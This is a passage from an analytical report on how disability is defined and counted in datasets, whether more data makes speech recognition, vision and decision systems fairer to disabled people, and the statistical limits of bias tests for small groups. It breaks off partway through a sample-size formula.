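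GALI can detect pain or depression that the six Washington Group questions miss, but answers depend on what people consider usual. A deaf woman who works and socialises in sign language may not feel limited in her usual activities, or may attribute any limitation to other people's failure to sign rather than to her health. The EU survey behind the 9.7% figure covers only private households, so it also leaves out disabled people who live in institutions.

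### Diagnosis, benefits and self-identification

A medical diagnosis records whether a clinician has found that a person meets the diagnostic criteria for a condition. It misses people who cannot see a suitable doctor and people whom the criteria describe badly. Aboulafia and colleagues report that the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people, therefore treats those who worked out for themselves that they are autistic as equal members of the community. A diagnosis also gives little information about the barriers a person faces, since two people with the same diagnosis may have very different working lives.

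Tests for disability benefits are stricter because they are used to ration money. The US Social Security Administration requires a medical condition that prevents someone from doing any substantial paid work and that has lasted or is expected to last at least 12 months, or is likely to result in death. Most disabled people who have jobs would fail this test. A list of benefit recipients would therefore represent disabled job applicants particularly poorly, although it might suit a system that processes benefit claims.

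The simplest approach is to ask people whether they consider themselves disabled. Each person decides what counts as disabled, and nobody has to produce a certificate. But many people with impairments answer no, some because they fear discrimination and others because they do not feel "disabled enough". Aboulafia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment, while only 12% identified as a person with a disability. The 64% probably includes people with minor conditions who face few barriers, so the gap between the two figures probably overstates the undercount.

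### How many disabled people should 10,000 records contain?

Suppose a provider wants a proportional sample of 10,000 adults. The number of disabled people it needs depends on the measure.

| Measure | Share | Number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe limitation in usual activities (EU, 2024) | 6.7% | 670 |
| At least "a lot of difficulty" with a basic activity (EU, 2022) | 9.7% | 970 |
| Identifies as a person with a disability (one survey of adults) | 12% | 1,200 |
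| Disabled under equality law (UK, working age) | 18% | 1,800 |
| Any limitation in usual activities (EU, 2024) | 23.9% | 2,390 |
| At least "some difficulty" with a basic activity (EU, 2022) | 37.0% | 3,700 |

The figures come from different years and populations, so only the rough differences matter. The table leaves out diagnosis and benefits because a count by diagnosis depends on which conditions are listed, and a count by benefit depends on the scheme's rules.

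The smaller groups do not necessarily fall entirely within the larger ones. If A people in a sample of N meet one test and B people meet another, the number who meet both is at least A + B − N, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of A and B. For the 970 people with a lot of difficulty and the 2,390 with any limitation, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 970. Zero is very unlikely, because most people who can barely walk will also report a limitation. But even if all 970 reported one, 1,420 of the 2,390 people with a limitation, or nearly 60%, would not count as disabled on the "a lot of difficulty" test.

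The two strictest groups might not match well either. If half of the 670 people with a severe limitation also belonged to the 970 with a lot of difficulty, the groups would share 335 people, or only about a quarter of the 1,305 identified by at least one test.

The right number also depends on the people the system will be used on. The Brussels Times' *Almost quarter of adults aged 16+ in EU living with disability* reports GALI figures of 7.1% for people aged 16 to 24 and 72.3% for those aged 85 and over. By this measure, a proportional sample of 10,000 would contain 710 disabled people for a system that screens school-leavers and 7,230 for one that allocates care to the very old.

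A provider could also reach any of these totals without including people with the disabilities that matter for its system. In the 2022 survey, 20.3% of adults had at least some difficulty seeing, but only 4.7% had difficulty communicating, and that question covers understanding others as well as being understood. The interview company could record 2,390 disabled speakers, exactly matching the EU's main measure, without including anyone who stammers.

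### One label, unrelated effects

"Disabled" covers an unusually wide range of people. Binns and Kirkham list conditions that British courts and tribunals have accepted as disabilities, including dyslexia, depression, schizophrenia, a back condition that prevents heavy lifting, a peanut allergy and severe eczema. In her Verfassungsblog post, Duell-Piening quotes the researcher Wald's remark that disability is "the most heterogeneous" of the characteristics that UK equality law protects.

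Disability is difficult to use as a category because different impairments affect the same system through unrelated mechanisms, or not at all. Variety alone would not make a category useless. Women also differ greatly from one another, but a developer can still learn something by comparing a speech system's results for women and men. The effects below are plausible examples, not measured results.

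| | Interview tool that scores speech | Software that ranks CVs | Timed online reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafness | May transcribe a deaf speaker's voice badly | May have no effect | May disadvantage someone whose first language is a sign language |
| Depression | May treat slow, quiet speech as lack of interest | May mark down a gap in employment | May penalise poor concentration |
| Dyslexia | May have no effect if the questions are spoken | May mark down spelling mistakes | May allow too little time |
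| Paraplegia | Usually no effect | May mark down a gap after an injury | Usually no effect |

Adding a hundred recordings of wheelchair users to the interview company's data would raise the share of disabled people in it, but would probably not help the tool process speech with a stammer.

EU employment law recognises differences among disabled people. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Disability discrimination in the EU* explains that an employer can discriminate on grounds of disability by treating some disabled workers worse than others in a comparable situation. An overall comparison between disabled and non-disabled workers could easily miss such discrimination.

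### Groups that depend on the task

For most systems, it makes more sense to start with what the system measures and ask whose results could be wrong. A voice system, for example, measures timing, pitch and pronunciation, so it could get results wrong for people who stammer, some people with Parkinson's disease, some who have had a stroke and some deaf speakers. These groups have little in common medically, but their speech may differ from the speech in the training data.

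Speech is irrelevant to software that ranks CVs, but gaps in employment may matter a great deal. In *Pauni*, a recent case on sick leave, the Court of Justice repeated that disabled workers are more likely to miss work through ill health, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Pauni recounts the counting of sick days*. Long absences can become gaps on a CV, so the relevant group might include people with cancer, depression or a back injury, but not a blind applicant who has worked without a break.

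This approach can also reduce the need for health data. A developer can identify gaps in employment from the dates on a CV without knowing why anyone stopped working. But labelling stammered recordings would still usually mean processing health data.

The approach has two drawbacks. A developer has to know in advance which features matter, and may overlook an effect that nobody has reported. The groups it produces also don't match those the law protects. People with gaps on their CVs include disabled people, but also parents, carers and people who have been made redundant. Disability law does protect some carers. Spinoy and colleagues explain that, since the *Coleman* case in 2008, EU law has generally covered workers who suffer discrimination because of someone else's disability. A developer who wants to know whether its CV software discriminates would therefore need some information about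 disability as well as the dates on CVs.

### Changing and multiple impairments

Many impairments vary over time, but a label in a dataset normally stays the same. Someone with multiple sclerosis may type quickly one week and slowly the next. UK law allows for this by including conditions that are likely to recur, and the Global Activity Limitation Indicator (GALI) covers a period of at least six months. A ten-minute recording can't show how someone's typing changes from week to week. For a system that analyses typing or speech, several recordings of one person on good and bad days might be more useful than single recordings of several people, although they would add only one person to the number represented in the dataset.

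People can also have more than one impairment. Eurostat found that people who reported difficulty with at least one of the six basic activities had difficulty with 2.1 of them on average. Someone who is deaf and blind cannot rely on the captions that help many deaf people or the audio that helps many blind people, so a dataset that represents each group separately may still not represent people who belong to both.

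If each of the six activities is either difficult or not, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations with at least one difficulty. If the 970 people in the table were spread evenly, each combination would have about 15 people. In reality, some combinations would be common and others might not appear at all, and the calculation leaves out differences in severity, age and cause.

### Health records as a substitute

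Health data, the usual substitute for data on disability, include some people who are not disabled and omit some who are. A list of people with pacemakers would include many who face no barrier at work, while a list of people with an autism diagnosis would omit autistic people whom doctors have not diagnosed.

The second kind of error can distort data in ways a headcount would not reveal. Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets*, studied 190 datasets made with disabled people and older adults between 1984 and 2021. The datasets included recordings of people with speech impairments, photographs taken by blind people and eye-tracking data from autistic children. Three annotators searched the published papers, web pages and files for each dataset and noted any information about age, gender and race. At least two people checked every entry.

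Age was available for 46.8% of the datasets, gender for 54.2% and race for only 4.7%, while 71 datasets gave no information on age, gender, race or education. The results for age were fairly good. Almost half of the datasets with age information included someone aged 65 or over, although datasets on autism, developmental conditions and learning disabilities had few older people. Men and boys made up 60.1% of contributors on average. Women and girls made up 50.2% of contributors in datasets on vision, but 33.1% in those on autism and 27.9% in those on developmental conditions.

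Whether the autism datasets under-represent women depends on the population they are compared with. Kamikubo and colleagues cite a common estimate that four males are diagnosed for every female, which would make diagnosed autistic people 20% female. Compared with that figure, women and girls were over-represented in the datasets. But there is growing evidence that the diagnostic criteria overlook many autistic women, partly because some hide their autistic traits. Compared with all autistic people, diagnosed or not, women may have been under-represented, as Kamikubo and colleagues conclude. A developer who matched the diagnosed population would reproduce the under-diagnosis of women in its data.

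Only nine datasets reported race, eight from American institutions and one from a British institution, and their categories were too inconsistent for the researchers to compare groups. The collection was not exhaustive and covered research data, so it does not show what companies held even in 2021. The researchers also warned that their groupings might not reflect how contributors saw themselves. For instance, many datasets on cognitive conditions also appeared under mobility or speech because they recorded people with Parkinson's disease.

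### The case for imperfect categories

Aboulafia and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, accept most of these difficulties. They distinguish legal, medical, social and identity-based definitions of disability and acknowledge that the differences make an accurate count hard, but they want organisations to collect disability data wherever they responsibly collect data on race or gender, with limits on what they collect and how they use it. They argue that incomplete data may be better than none and that organisations can improve their methods as they go. If everyone waited for a perfect definition, people harmed by an algorithm would find it hard to show that their cases were part of a pattern.

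They are right about public statistics. A survey question can miss many disabled people and still reveal inequality if it misses them in roughly the same way each time. In 2025, 24.9% of people at risk of poverty in the EU reported moderate or severe difficulty walking, compared with 16.9% of others, according to The Brussels Times' *Poverty linked to sharp rise in severe health difficulties, EU data reveals* (2026). Governments can use this figure to plan support even though the question does not cover depression or dyslexia. The American census dispute also supports their argument, because campaigners fought to keep a flawed set of questions when the alternative would have left many disabled people out of the count.

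The argument also applies to much of the monitoring by civil rights agencies. In comments to the White House's science office, CDT (2024) suggested using disability data to prepare guidance on discrimination in jobs and housing, and to examine how governments run benefit schemes. A broad category can work well here, especially for benefits. If an algorithm cuts the care hours of people an agency has already assessed as disabled, the agency knows whose records to examine and does not need a definition that would also work for a speech recognition system.

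Civil rights law itself is a weaker precedent for dataset labels. A court decides whether one person was disabled in one job, after hearing evidence about her impairment and the barriers she met. The Court of Justice could leave its definition flexible because a judge would apply it to the facts of each case. A developer has to label thousands of people in advance, often without knowing which employers will use the system or what barriers people will face in those jobs.

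The argument applies least well to training data. Aboulafia and colleagues expect better data to produce better results, but a developer cannot learn from a general disability question which examples a particular system lacks. They also recommend developing new measures with disabled people, which could help. The interview company could ask people who stammer whether time limits, countdown clocks or the lack of a human listener change how they speak, and record them under those conditions.

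## Does more data about disabled people make AI systems fairer to them?

The interview company's tool transcribes an applicant's speech and then scores her answer. Transcription is a recognition task, like spotting a pedestrian or naming an object in a photograph. It has a right answer, which a careful listener can usually supply. Scoring is a decision task, like ranking CVs or choosing which benefit claims to investigate. The labels for a decision task usually record how people treated earlier applicants, and that treatment may have been unfair. More data about disabled people has clearly improved recognition. The evidence that it improves decisions is much weaker, and there are good reasons to expect that it often won't.

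### How far has more data improved speech recognition?

Most of the evidence concerns dysarthria, a group of disorders that reduce control of the muscles used for speech. Its causes include Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. In earlier studies summarised in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), speech recognition systems often got more than 30% of words wrong for moderately affected speakers and more than 60% for severely affected ones.

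A shortage of data was one likely cause. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025).

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added 1,158 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 speakers, gathered by Google's Project Euphonia, to roughly 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. They trained a large Google model on the mixture and tested it on different speakers and phrases. The new model made 33% fewer word errors on prompted phrases and 26% fewer in unscripted conversation, and it did no worse on typical speech.

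The added recordings made up only about 1% of the transcribed speech, so a small share of the data can have a large effect. The researchers also varied how often these recordings were used in training, and a moderate setting worked best. At a setting a hundred times higher, the error rate for mildly affected speakers was 15.1%, worse than the 10.7% with no Euphonia recordings. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that models trained only on Euphonia recordings or only on ordinary read speech performed poorly on new disordered speech, while a model trained on a mixture of the two performed much better.

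The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, shares its recordings with outside researchers. A 2025 competition used about 415 hours of its speech from 524 people. Zheng and colleagues used version 2 of Whisper as the baseline, and it had a word error rate of 17.82% on new speakers and new sentences. The best team reduced this to 8.11%, but 10 of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline even though every team had access to the same training data.

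Training on additional ordinary speech does not necessarily help. OpenAI trained version 3 of Whisper on several times as much audio as version 2, yet version 3 did worse on the same test, with an error rate of 22.81%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the extra audio may not be the reason.

People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73.4% of the competition's training speech, but the five best systems improved more for people with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. The word error rate fell from 16.9% to an average of 7.4% for speakers with ALS, and from 17.1% to 10.1% for those with Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. They could not report separate results for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because the test included too few speakers with each.

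For its second competition, in 2026, the Speech Accessibility Project built a larger corpus with a better balance between conditions. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, entered a public model they had trained further on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. Their best entry got 7.81% of characters wrong, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. In a separate comparison on 41 new speakers, further training cut character errors from 20.4% to 8.5% for people with cerebral palsy and from 14.7% to 7.0% for people with Down syndrome. Those groups had only nine and seven speakers, so the figures are uncertain.

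Both studies also compared speakers by how hard they were to understand.

| Study and measure | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin and colleagues, words wrong | Mild | 10.7% | 7.3% | 32% |
| | Moderate | 29.5% | 19.6% | 34% |
| | Severe | 48.1% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, characters wrong in new sentences | Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| | Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
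| | Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| | Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The two sets of rates are not comparable because one counts words and the other counts characters, and because the speakers were grouped differently. Speech therapists rated severity for Project Euphonia, while Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them.

In both studies, the speakers with the worst results gained the most. Whether the systems became fairer depends partly on the measure. In the Google study, the gap in error rates between speakers with mild and severe speech impairments shrank from 37.4 percentage points to 24.0, but the system still got 31% of the words of severely impaired speakers wrong, more than four times the rate for mildly impaired speakers. An interview tool with that error rate would still be a poor way to assess an applicant.

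These results count against part of Philippa Duell-Piening's argument in her Verfassungsblog post, where she wrote that there is "poor evidence" that disability data addresses bias. The evidence is now good for dysarthric speech, although it also supports her doubts about the people who differ most from everyone else.

### Who still gets poor results?

Some tests make the progress look greater than it is. Many recordings in the Illinois corpus are of several people reading the same sentences aloud, so a test may include sentences that were in the model's training data. In the hardest group in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the trained model got 16.4% of characters wrong across all recordings but 30.6% on new sentences. The second figure is more relevant to job interviews, where applicants give answers that aren't drawn from the training data.

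Unscripted speech is also harder to recognize. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), a model was trained on the project's recordings. For highly affected speakers, it got 7.92% of words wrong in commands to a digital assistant and 30.51% in spontaneous speech, which is much closer to an interview answer.

Language coverage is another limit, and an important one for an EU law. *CANDOR* (2026) describes a corpus of about 2,055 dysarthric speakers in 15 languages. It has no speakers for 57 of the 90 combinations of language and condition, and 165 of its 166 speakers with Down syndrome come from the Illinois project's English recordings. Some of the benefit of English data may carry over to other languages. Rachid Riad of the French company Callyope told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that its data had also improved recognition on his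 company's own recordings in several languages, but he gave no figures.

All this evidence is indirect for the applicant who stammers. The Illinois recordings came from people with five conditions, none of which was stammering, although seven speakers in the first competition's data stammered in very long runs. Google's training set included 50 people who stammer, but the study reported results by severity, not condition.

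### Why rare cases can stay outliers

Guo and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI techniques may overlook some disabled people as outliers even when the data include them. This can happen before training starts. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes how analysts who "clean" data to find dominant patterns remove unusual records as noise. For example, a recording with long silences might look like a faulty file.

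Records kept after data cleaning may still have little effect on how the system treats new cases. A model does best on cases that resemble many of its training examples. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly and with a flat pitch, so a new speaker who does the same resembles many others in the corpus. Someone whose cerebral palsy gives her speech an unusual rhythm may resemble almost nobody in it, including other people with cerebral palsy.

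Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that including a particular person's speech in the training data may not be enough for a model to recognise that person well. They trained a model on recordings from 300 people and tested it on other recordings from the same people. On new sentences, it got 5.0% of characters wrong for these familiar speakers and 6.4% for strangers, so being in the training data was linked to only a modest advantage. For the 30 familiar speakers with the highest error rates, it got 29.0% wrong on new sentences but only 5.8% on sentences the same person had recorded for training. The contrast is exaggerated because the researchers picked those 30 for the model's poor performance on them, but the model had clearly learned some of their specific sentences much better than their speech in general.

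Developers can also overlook rare cases when they choose between versions of a system. Nguyen and colleagues tried many changes and found that several made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers without changing the overall result. A company that looked only at the average would have had no reason to reject those changes.

One alternative is to adapt the system to each person. Duell-Piening notes that the researcher Wald proposed personalisation in place of classification. Tobin and colleagues compared models on a small set of phrases. The large general model got 17.5% of words wrong after training on Euphonia data, while much smaller models, each adapted to one speaker, got 11.3% wrong.

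But personalisation requires more work from the disabled person. Tobin and colleagues point out that recording enough speech can be hard for people whose condition affects their literacy, dexterity, cognition or stamina, and that a personal model may work less well over time. Personalisation suits a phone that someone uses every day, but a disabled applicant may use an interview platform only once, and training it first would be extra work that other applicants don't have.

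### Images and the backward-moving wheelchair

*Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users* (Massiceti et al., 2024) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a computer vision model that matches images with text. Some of the images came from ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind and partially sighted people made of their belongings. On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on images taken by blind and partially sighted people than on images from the web. They had trouble with poor lighting, for instance, and with objects that mainly disabled people use. In some situations, as few as five example images of an object reduced the problem. As with speech, a small amount of relevant data could help more than a large amount of general data.

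A well-known story seems to suggest that more data does not help. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, tested models meant to guide autonomous vehicles by showing them footage of a friend who often propels herself backwards in a wheelchair. All of them would have run her over. Developers told Treviranus that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she tested the improved versions, they made the same mistake "with greater confidence".

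The account comes from a blog post that Treviranus published on 30 October 2018, which *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes at length. The quoted passage does not name the models or their developers, and it gives no number of trials, measure of confidence or description of the data used to improve the models. Treviranus wrote that she could "only presume" that the error grew because the models had learned from the average wheelchair that wheelchairs travel in the opposite direction.

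In her 2017 article, she describes a friend called Adam who pushes himself backwards with his feet because he has cerebral palsy. She warns that automated vehicles may misinterpret his movements, but she reports no test. This is a first-hand anecdote without enough published detail for anyone to replicate it, and it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

The mechanism Treviranus suggests is real, though, and simple arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose a program starts with no information about which way wheelchairs move, and then observes n of them, all moving forwards. A standard rule, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next one will move forwards at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 wheelchairs the estimate is about 92%, and after 1,000 it is 99.9%. The extra data makes the program more accurate for wheelchairs in general, but it also makes its prediction for Treviranus's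 friend, who moves backwards, wrong with higher confidence. Even if 10 of the 1,000 had moved backwards, the estimate would be 98.9%.

Whittaker and colleagues conclude from the story that no amount of additional data can solve the problem, but this goes too far. A vision system can use more than the average direction of travel, and examples of people pushing backwards with their feet could teach it to look for feet on the ground or a turned head. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, recommends better datasets for vehicle safety, along with other measures such as outside oversight.

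Oversight would matter even with good data. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Whittaker and colleagues recount that the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and that investigators found it failed to recognise pedestrians outside crossings. More pictures of people with bicycles might have made the classification more consistent, but would not necessarily have corrected a system that did not account for people crossing there.

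### Why decisions are different

Suppose employers in the past hired 20% of non-disabled applicants but only 10% of equally qualified disabled applicants. A developer trains a model on their records to predict who will be hired. With records of 100 disabled applicants, the model's estimate of their hiring rate will typically be wrong by about three percentage points, because √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03. With 10,000 records, the typical error falls to 0.3 points. More data therefore makes the model reproduce the discrimination more accurately, because its estimate gets closer to 10% when a fair employer would have hired 20%.

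This problem is much smaller in transcription because a listener can check the recording. If earlier annotators misheard a stammered word, someone can correct the label, as Sridhar did. An employer has no similar way to check how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

More data can still help with some decisions. Yilmaz and Parziale (2026), in *Do the EHDS, GDPR and AI Act Protect Against the Risk*, use a distinction from the economics of discrimination. Better information about individuals should help when a decision-maker treats people unfairly because it lacks that information and relies on group averages. Unfairness rooted deeper in institutions calls for wider reform. Suppose a model has learned, mainly from non-disabled workers, that a long gap in employment predicts poor performance. Records of people who returned to work after an illness and did well could correct that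 prediction, as long as their managers had judged them fairly.

Some decision systems measure the wrong thing. Whittaker and colleagues describe how HireVue built interview models in 2019 from examples of employees whom a client firm had rewarded and promoted. They argue that no scientific evidence linked tone of voice or facial features to competence at work, and that including disabled people in the training data would not answer that objection. If a steady speaking pace is unrelated to ability, it is not a good reason to reject a candidate, even when the recordings used for training are fully representative.

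### CVs that mention disability

Audits of language models suggest that stereotypes can be a bigger problem than missing data. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the CV of one of the researchers. They made six versions, each adding an award, scholarship, panel appearance and membership connected with disability. One version referred to disability in general, and the others to autism, blindness, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy. They then had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, compare each version with the original ten times for a research job.

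The enhanced CVs contained everything in the original and more, so they should arguably have come first every time, but they did so in only 15 of 60 comparisons. When the researchers gave the model written instructions to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice, the enhanced CVs came first in 37 of 60. The improvement was uneven. The autism CV came first in three of its ten comparisons, and the depression CV still came first in only two.

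The instructions changed the results without any disabled people's CVs being added to the training data, so the model had already learned enough to rank many of these CVs more favourably. The study is small, covering one person's CV and one job, and it cannot fully separate bias against disability from bias against diversity work in general. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its rankings are little evidence of how current models rank CVs.

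*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a newer and broader audit, tested six language models on 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste. It looked for harmful treatment such as presenting a disabled candidate as an inspiration or a token hire. These harms increased markedly when the candidate was disabled, and some increased further when the candidate was also a woman or from a marginalised caste. The audit measured what the models wrote about candidates, so it doesn't show how many disabled people an employer using these models would reject.

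Whittaker and colleagues cite work by Hutchinson and colleagues showing that a model for moderating online conversations rated texts that mentioned disability as more "toxic", and that a model for judging sentiment rated them as more negative. A shortage of data about disability is unlikely to explain these ratings, because developers train such models on vast collections of text that include a great deal of writing about it. Much of that writing is negative. In a 2020 paper, *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson and colleagues found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were over-represented in texts that discussed mental illness.

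A collection of text that was perfectly representative of what people write about mental illness would contain these associations too, so it would be a poor guide to people with mental illness. A developer could add more accurate text, such as disabled people's writing about their own work, but this deliberate correction would make the collection less representative of existing text.

### A disability benefit in a risk score

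In one French example, disabled people were plainly present in the data. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, gives claimants a risk score and uses it to choose whose claims to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions of the scoring system and published an analysis in 2023. It found that several signs of disadvantage raised the score, including low income and unemployment, as did receiving the allowance for disabled adults while working.

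A score used to select benefit claims for checks can harm disabled people even if the statistics behind it are accurate. People who combine a disability allowance with wages face complicated rules and changing earnings, so their claims may well contain more mistakes. If so, more records of disabled claimants would confirm the pattern, and the agency would go on checking them more often. Better data could help if the agency had overestimated their error rate, but the agency would still have to decide whether disabled people should face more investigations because the rules they must follow are harder.

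The score could also distort the data used to build its next version. The agency will find more errors among the people it checks most often, and a developer could mistake those extra errors for a sign of higher risk. Article 10 requires providers to look for this kind of feedback loop. Random checks would reduce the distortion.

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it discriminates and breaches data protection law. Neither argument depends on the data including too few disabled people.

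### Good data and a harmful threshold

Yilmaz and Parziale argue that a health system could comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's rules on sharing health data and still disadvantage disabled people. They call this "numerical discrimination", in which a neutral-looking threshold systematically but unintentionally undervalues groups that are small or varied.

Their argument is about which treatments a public health system should fund. Some agencies measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health counts as less. These agencies divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces, and are more likely to recommend the treatment if the result is below a threshold.

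Suppose a treatment costs €180,000 per patient and gives each patient ten more years of life. For patients whose health the agency rates at 1.0, those years count as 10 QALYs, at €18,000 each. For disabled patients whose health it rates at 0.6, the same ten years count as 6 QALYs, at €30,000 each. If the threshold is €25,000 per QALY, the treatment meets it only for the first group. These figures are invented, and real agencies consider other factors, but they show that the disadvantage can come from the formula. Recording more disabled patients would make the 0.6 estimate more precise but wouldn't change the result.

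Yilmaz and Parziale think that new EU rules could add a second disadvantage. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on sharing health data, datasets may carry a label that grades their quality and usefulness. Large, standardised datasets are likely to score well, but data on rare diseases or complex combinations of conditions are often fragmented and may score badly. Agencies may then give those data less weight. Even if a country accepts a higher cost per QALY for rare diseases, a low data grade could undermine the evidence for a treatment.

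This second disadvantage is a prediction, and Yilmaz and Parziale report no case in which a label led an agency to refuse a treatment. One of the label's criteria is how well a dataset represents the population, which could help disabled people. More data could also help, because a larger and better-organised dataset on a rare condition might earn a higher grade. But more data would not change how QALYs value a year of a disabled person's life. Yilmaz and Parziale therefore want regulators to examine both how representative the data are and how a threshold distributes benefits between groups.

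### When can more data be expected to help?

More data is most likely to help when a lack of suitable examples caused the error and someone can establish the right answer without relying on past treatment of disabled people. The new examples also need to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. The interview company would need recordings of unscripted answers, given in the applicant's language and under the same time limit. Shorter recordings of many people who stammer in different ways would be much more useful than a thousand sentences read aloud by one person.

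The developer must then avoid discarding unusual recordings as faults, choose a suitable mixture of stammered and fluent speech, and reject changes that improve the average result but make results worse for the speakers who already have the worst ones. It should measure progress on people and sentences that are not in the training data. Someone whose speech is unlike any in the data may need a personalised system or another way to take the interview.

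Collecting recordings in this way could well improve the company's transcripts, but the company should treat the score separately. If the score's labels come from managers who passed over people who stammer, the company needs a better measure of who can do the job. If a steady speaking pace raises the score, the company can stop measuring pace without any data about anyone's disability.

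## What can bias tests show about small and varied groups?

Even if the interview company stopped scoring pace, it would not know whether its tool rejected too many disabled applicants. To find out, it would normally run a bias test, which compares a system's outputs or errors between groups of people. These tests work best for large groups whose members the system affects in similar ways, and disabled people are rarely such a group. Testing all disabled applicants together can miss that a tool rejects everyone with one condition, but testing each condition separately often involves too few people to detect anything but an extreme difference.

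### The usual measures

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes fairness metrics as attempts to quantify unequal treatment. Four are especially common. In the table, *a* is the group of concern, *b* is the comparison group, and *s* is the share of each group that the tool selects.

| Measure | Formula | Result if the groups are treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | sₐ − s_b | 0 |
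| Selection-rate ratio | sₐ ÷ s_b | 1 |
| True-positive rate | suitable people selected ÷ all suitable people | The same in both groups |
| Calibration | among people with a score of x%, the share who prove suitable | x% in both groups |

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment regulation, treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

All four measures require enough people in each group and reliable information about who belongs to it. The true-positive rate and calibration also require a trustworthy record of who was suitable, which an employer rarely has for applicants it turned away. Both also rely on comparisons between smaller numbers of people. If 20 of 50 applicants who stammer are suitable, the true-positive rate is calculated from those 20 alone. A calibration test that sorts the 50 into ten score bands has an average of five people in each.

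The measures can also conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group b are suitable, but only 20 of 100 in group a. The tool selects 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are suitable. It therefore selects 50 people from group b (40 suitable and 10 unsuitable) and 20 from group a (16 suitable and 4 unsuitable). The true-positive rates are equal, but the selection-rate ratio is 20%/50% = 0.4, far below four-fifths.

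Meding notes that some fairness metrics cannot be satisfied at the same time. A developer can therefore pick whichever one makes its system look fair, which researchers call "fairness hacking". The AI Act leaves providers room to do this because it does not define bias.

### How a pooled test can miss an excluded group

A pooled test treats all disabled people as one group. Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom are disabled. It selects 20% of the non-disabled applicants and 20% of 950 disabled applicants, but none of the other 50, who stammer. The pooled selection rate for disabled applicants is still 19%.

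- Disabled applicants selected: (950 × 0.20) + (50 × 0) = 190
- Selection rate for disabled applicants: 190 ÷ 1,000 = 19%
- Selection-rate ratio: 19% ÷ 20% = 0.95

The tool easily passes the four-fifths rule. A test of statistical significance would not flag the one-point difference either, because chance alone typically moves the difference between groups of these sizes by about 1.3 percentage points. The tool could automatically reject as many as 200 of the 1,000 disabled applicants and still pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.8.

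If the company tested the 50 applicants separately, it would find the problem. A tool with a true selection rate of 20% would select none of 50 people with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The group is therefore large enough to reveal total exclusion, but only if the company knows who is in it and checks their results.

### How many people does a test need?

Smaller disadvantages are much harder to detect. For a group of n people with an expected selection rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 people and a rate of 20%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.111, or about 11 percentage points. A fair tool could easily select anywhere from 9% to 31% of the group by chance.

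The four-fifths rule is unreliable for a group of 50 people. If the comparison group's selection rate is 20%, a tool fails the rule when it selects fewer than eight of the 50. A fair tool would do that about 19% of the time by chance. A tool that had cut the group's true selection rate to 14%, a clear breach of the rule, would pass about 40% of the time.

To detect a fall from 20% to 14% reliably, the company needs a larger group. Statisticians commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the approximate number of people needed is

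n = [(1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.14 × 0.86)) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)]²

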